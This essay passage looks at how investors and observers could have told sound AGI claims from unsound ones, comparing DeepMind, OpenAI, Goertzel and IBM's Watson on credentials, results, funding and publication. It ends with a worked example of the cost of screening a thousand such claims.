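Goertzel was probably right about what Google was doing in 2007, but his reasons have held up poorly. He thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem that a company devoted to "great coding + lots of data" could not solve. A friend who had failed to get a job at Google predicted that the company would end up far from AGI, with a "cute toolbox" of clever algorithms fed with masses of raw data, which is a fair description of an LLM. Goertzel also predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather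 than build it. Google did buy DeepMind in 2014, but in 2017 its own researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

In his 2010 post, Goertzel wrote that neural networks had, unsurprisingly, failed to lead to AGI. No other approach had led to AGI by then either, including his own design. Legg had much the same information and favored neural networks, so not everyone in the AGI community made Goertzel's mistake.

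People in the community also underestimated what money could do, even though many of them were seeking funding. A survey of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference asked how $100 billion of funding would change their predictions, though a typo meant that some were asked about $1 billion instead. AI Impacts reports that the funding changed their predictions by only a few years. They may have been right about 2009, when nobody knew which method to fund. Once researchers had a method that kept improving with more computing power, large sums made a big difference.

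Even DeepMind was slow to see this, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, which says that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Altman recalls in *Ten years* that several results in 2017 had convinced OpenAI's founders that they needed "massive computational power". In one, a language model had learned to recognise whether a text was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to do so.

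### Could anyone have told at the time?

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that worrying about AI was a distraction for charities. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he tries to work out how he went wrong. He says he assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. Both rules of thumb work well most of the time, and he admits that this kind of speculation has gone badly wrong elsewhere, for example among the futurists who called themselves Extropians.

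Matthews now puts much more trust in the people who took AI seriously early on. That trust is reasonable on the broad question of whether AI will matter, but it helps much less in judging a particular inventor, since the same circles produced Yudkowsky's plan to build a self-improving AI by 2010. An investor in those years needed signs that distinguished DeepMind or OpenAI from the projects around them.

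| Sign | DeepMind, 2010 | OpenAI, 2015 | Goertzel, 2010 | IBM's Watson, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Doctorates in neuroscience and AI | Leading experts in neural networks | Trained mathematician who had led 45 people | Large corporate research team |
| Intermediate results | None | None of its own | About 40% of a design | Won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| Funding | £2 million | $1 billion promised | Enough for a handful of people | More than $1 billion |
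| Published methods | None | None | Open code and a long book | Papers on the design |

In 2010, credentials would not have helped an investor much in judging DeepMind. Hassabis had brilliant ones, but his previous company, a games studio, had promised a vast political simulation, released a cut-down version to lukewarm reviews and closed. If DeepMind had failed, people would now cite that studio as an obvious warning. Credentials were more useful in 2015, because OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, had already succeeded with the method that OpenAI meant to use. He had helped build the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Such a record is better evidence for an investor than a doctorate or a famous university.

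Results were the best sign that a claim should not be dismissed, but they came late. In December 2013 DeepMind showed that one program could learn seven old Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier programs at six of them and a human expert at three. Deep Blue could play only chess, so an observer could have seen at the time that this was a step towards generality. Google bought the company within weeks for $600 million, and an investor who had waited for the evidence would have had to compete with that offer. Waiting did no harm to people who only wanted to know what to believe.

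Even good results are better evidence of a team's ability than of whether its approach will lead to AGI. DeepMind expected to reach AGI largely through games and rewards, but language models then went further. Watson also had a striking result, and The New Yorker reported in 2015 that IBM had committed more than a billion dollars to it. Watson would have passed every test in the table, yet today's LLMs draw very little on it.

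A ranking by funding would have placed DeepMind low in 2010. Its £2 million (roughly $3 million) was far less than SingularityNET raised in a minute seven years later. A large sum shows that a project can afford big experiments, which became essential, but as evidence for the project's claims it shows only that somebody else was convinced. Thiel was attracted partly by how few people agreed with him, so an investor who waited for wide agreement would have missed the company.

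The test is whether other people can use a project's method to get the same result, and in 2010 nobody could do that with any of the AGI designs. Publication doesn't distinguish the projects, because Murray and Goertzel published a great deal, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had published anything when it started.

So an investor in 2010 had little reason to choose DeepMind over several other projects, and Thiel made a good bet that the evidence didn't require. By the end of 2013, a careful person could have avoided the mistake of dismissing DeepMind. OpenAI in 2015 was between these two cases, because it had no results but was hiring people who had produced them elsewhere.

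### A thousand claims

Suppose that 1,000 people claim to have a route to AGI and two of the claims are sound. A quick screen based on imperfect signs passes 90% of the sound claims and 5% of the unsound ones. On average, it passes 1.8 sound claims and 49.9 unsound ones, about 52 in all. A claim that passes is still very likely unsound, but its chance of being sound has risen from one in 500 to about one in 29.

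Someone who dismisses all 1,000 claims unread will be right 998 times. The screen makes more mistakes, wrongly passing about 50 claims, but the person who dismisses everything is certain to miss both of the claims that matter. Counting correct verdicts is therefore a poor way to judge a sceptic, because wrongly dismissing a claim and wrongly passing one have different consequences.

Suppose also that the quick screen costs $100 per claim, and that a full examination costs $20,000, takes a specialist four weeks and is always correct. Screening all 1,000 claims and then examining the 52 that pass would cost about $1.1 million, or roughly $630,000 for each sound claim found, and would take four years of specialist time. Examining all 1,000 without screening would cost $20 million and take about 77 years of specialist time. It would find only 0.2 more sound claims on average, at about $94 million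 for each extra one.

Google paid more than six times that for DeepMind, so if money were the only constraint, a rich enough buyer might examine every claim. But DeepMind is an example chosen with hindsight, and most sound ideas would be worth far less to the person who checked them. Specialists are also scarce, and examining hopeless designs takes them away from other research.

The harm done by ignoring a sound claim depends on whether the inventor has anywhere else to go. DeepMind needed only one investor, so those who declined missed a profit but did not stop the research. An unknown inventor with only one possible backer is in a worse position. In 2009, a year before he started DeepMind, Legg proposed reducing both kinds of loss with an organisation like a venture capital fund, which would back several promising AGI teams at once and drop those that made no progress. Such a fund does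 not have to pick the winner at the start, as long as it is willing to withdraw funding.

Governments can prepare for AGI without deciding which inventor is right. O hEigeartaigh told Barfield that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, people would put some time into planning for it. A small chance of AGI can justify similar planning, but not sending money to an inventor with a design for it.

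Chatbots make screening less efficient by increasing the number of unsound claims. If there were 100,000 claims and still only two sound ones, the same screen would pass about 5,000, and specialists would have to examine nearly 2,800 for each sound one they found. One remedy is to accept only programs that a computer can score on hidden tasks, as the ARC Prize competition does, but in 2015 that rule would have excluded OpenAI, which had no program to submit.
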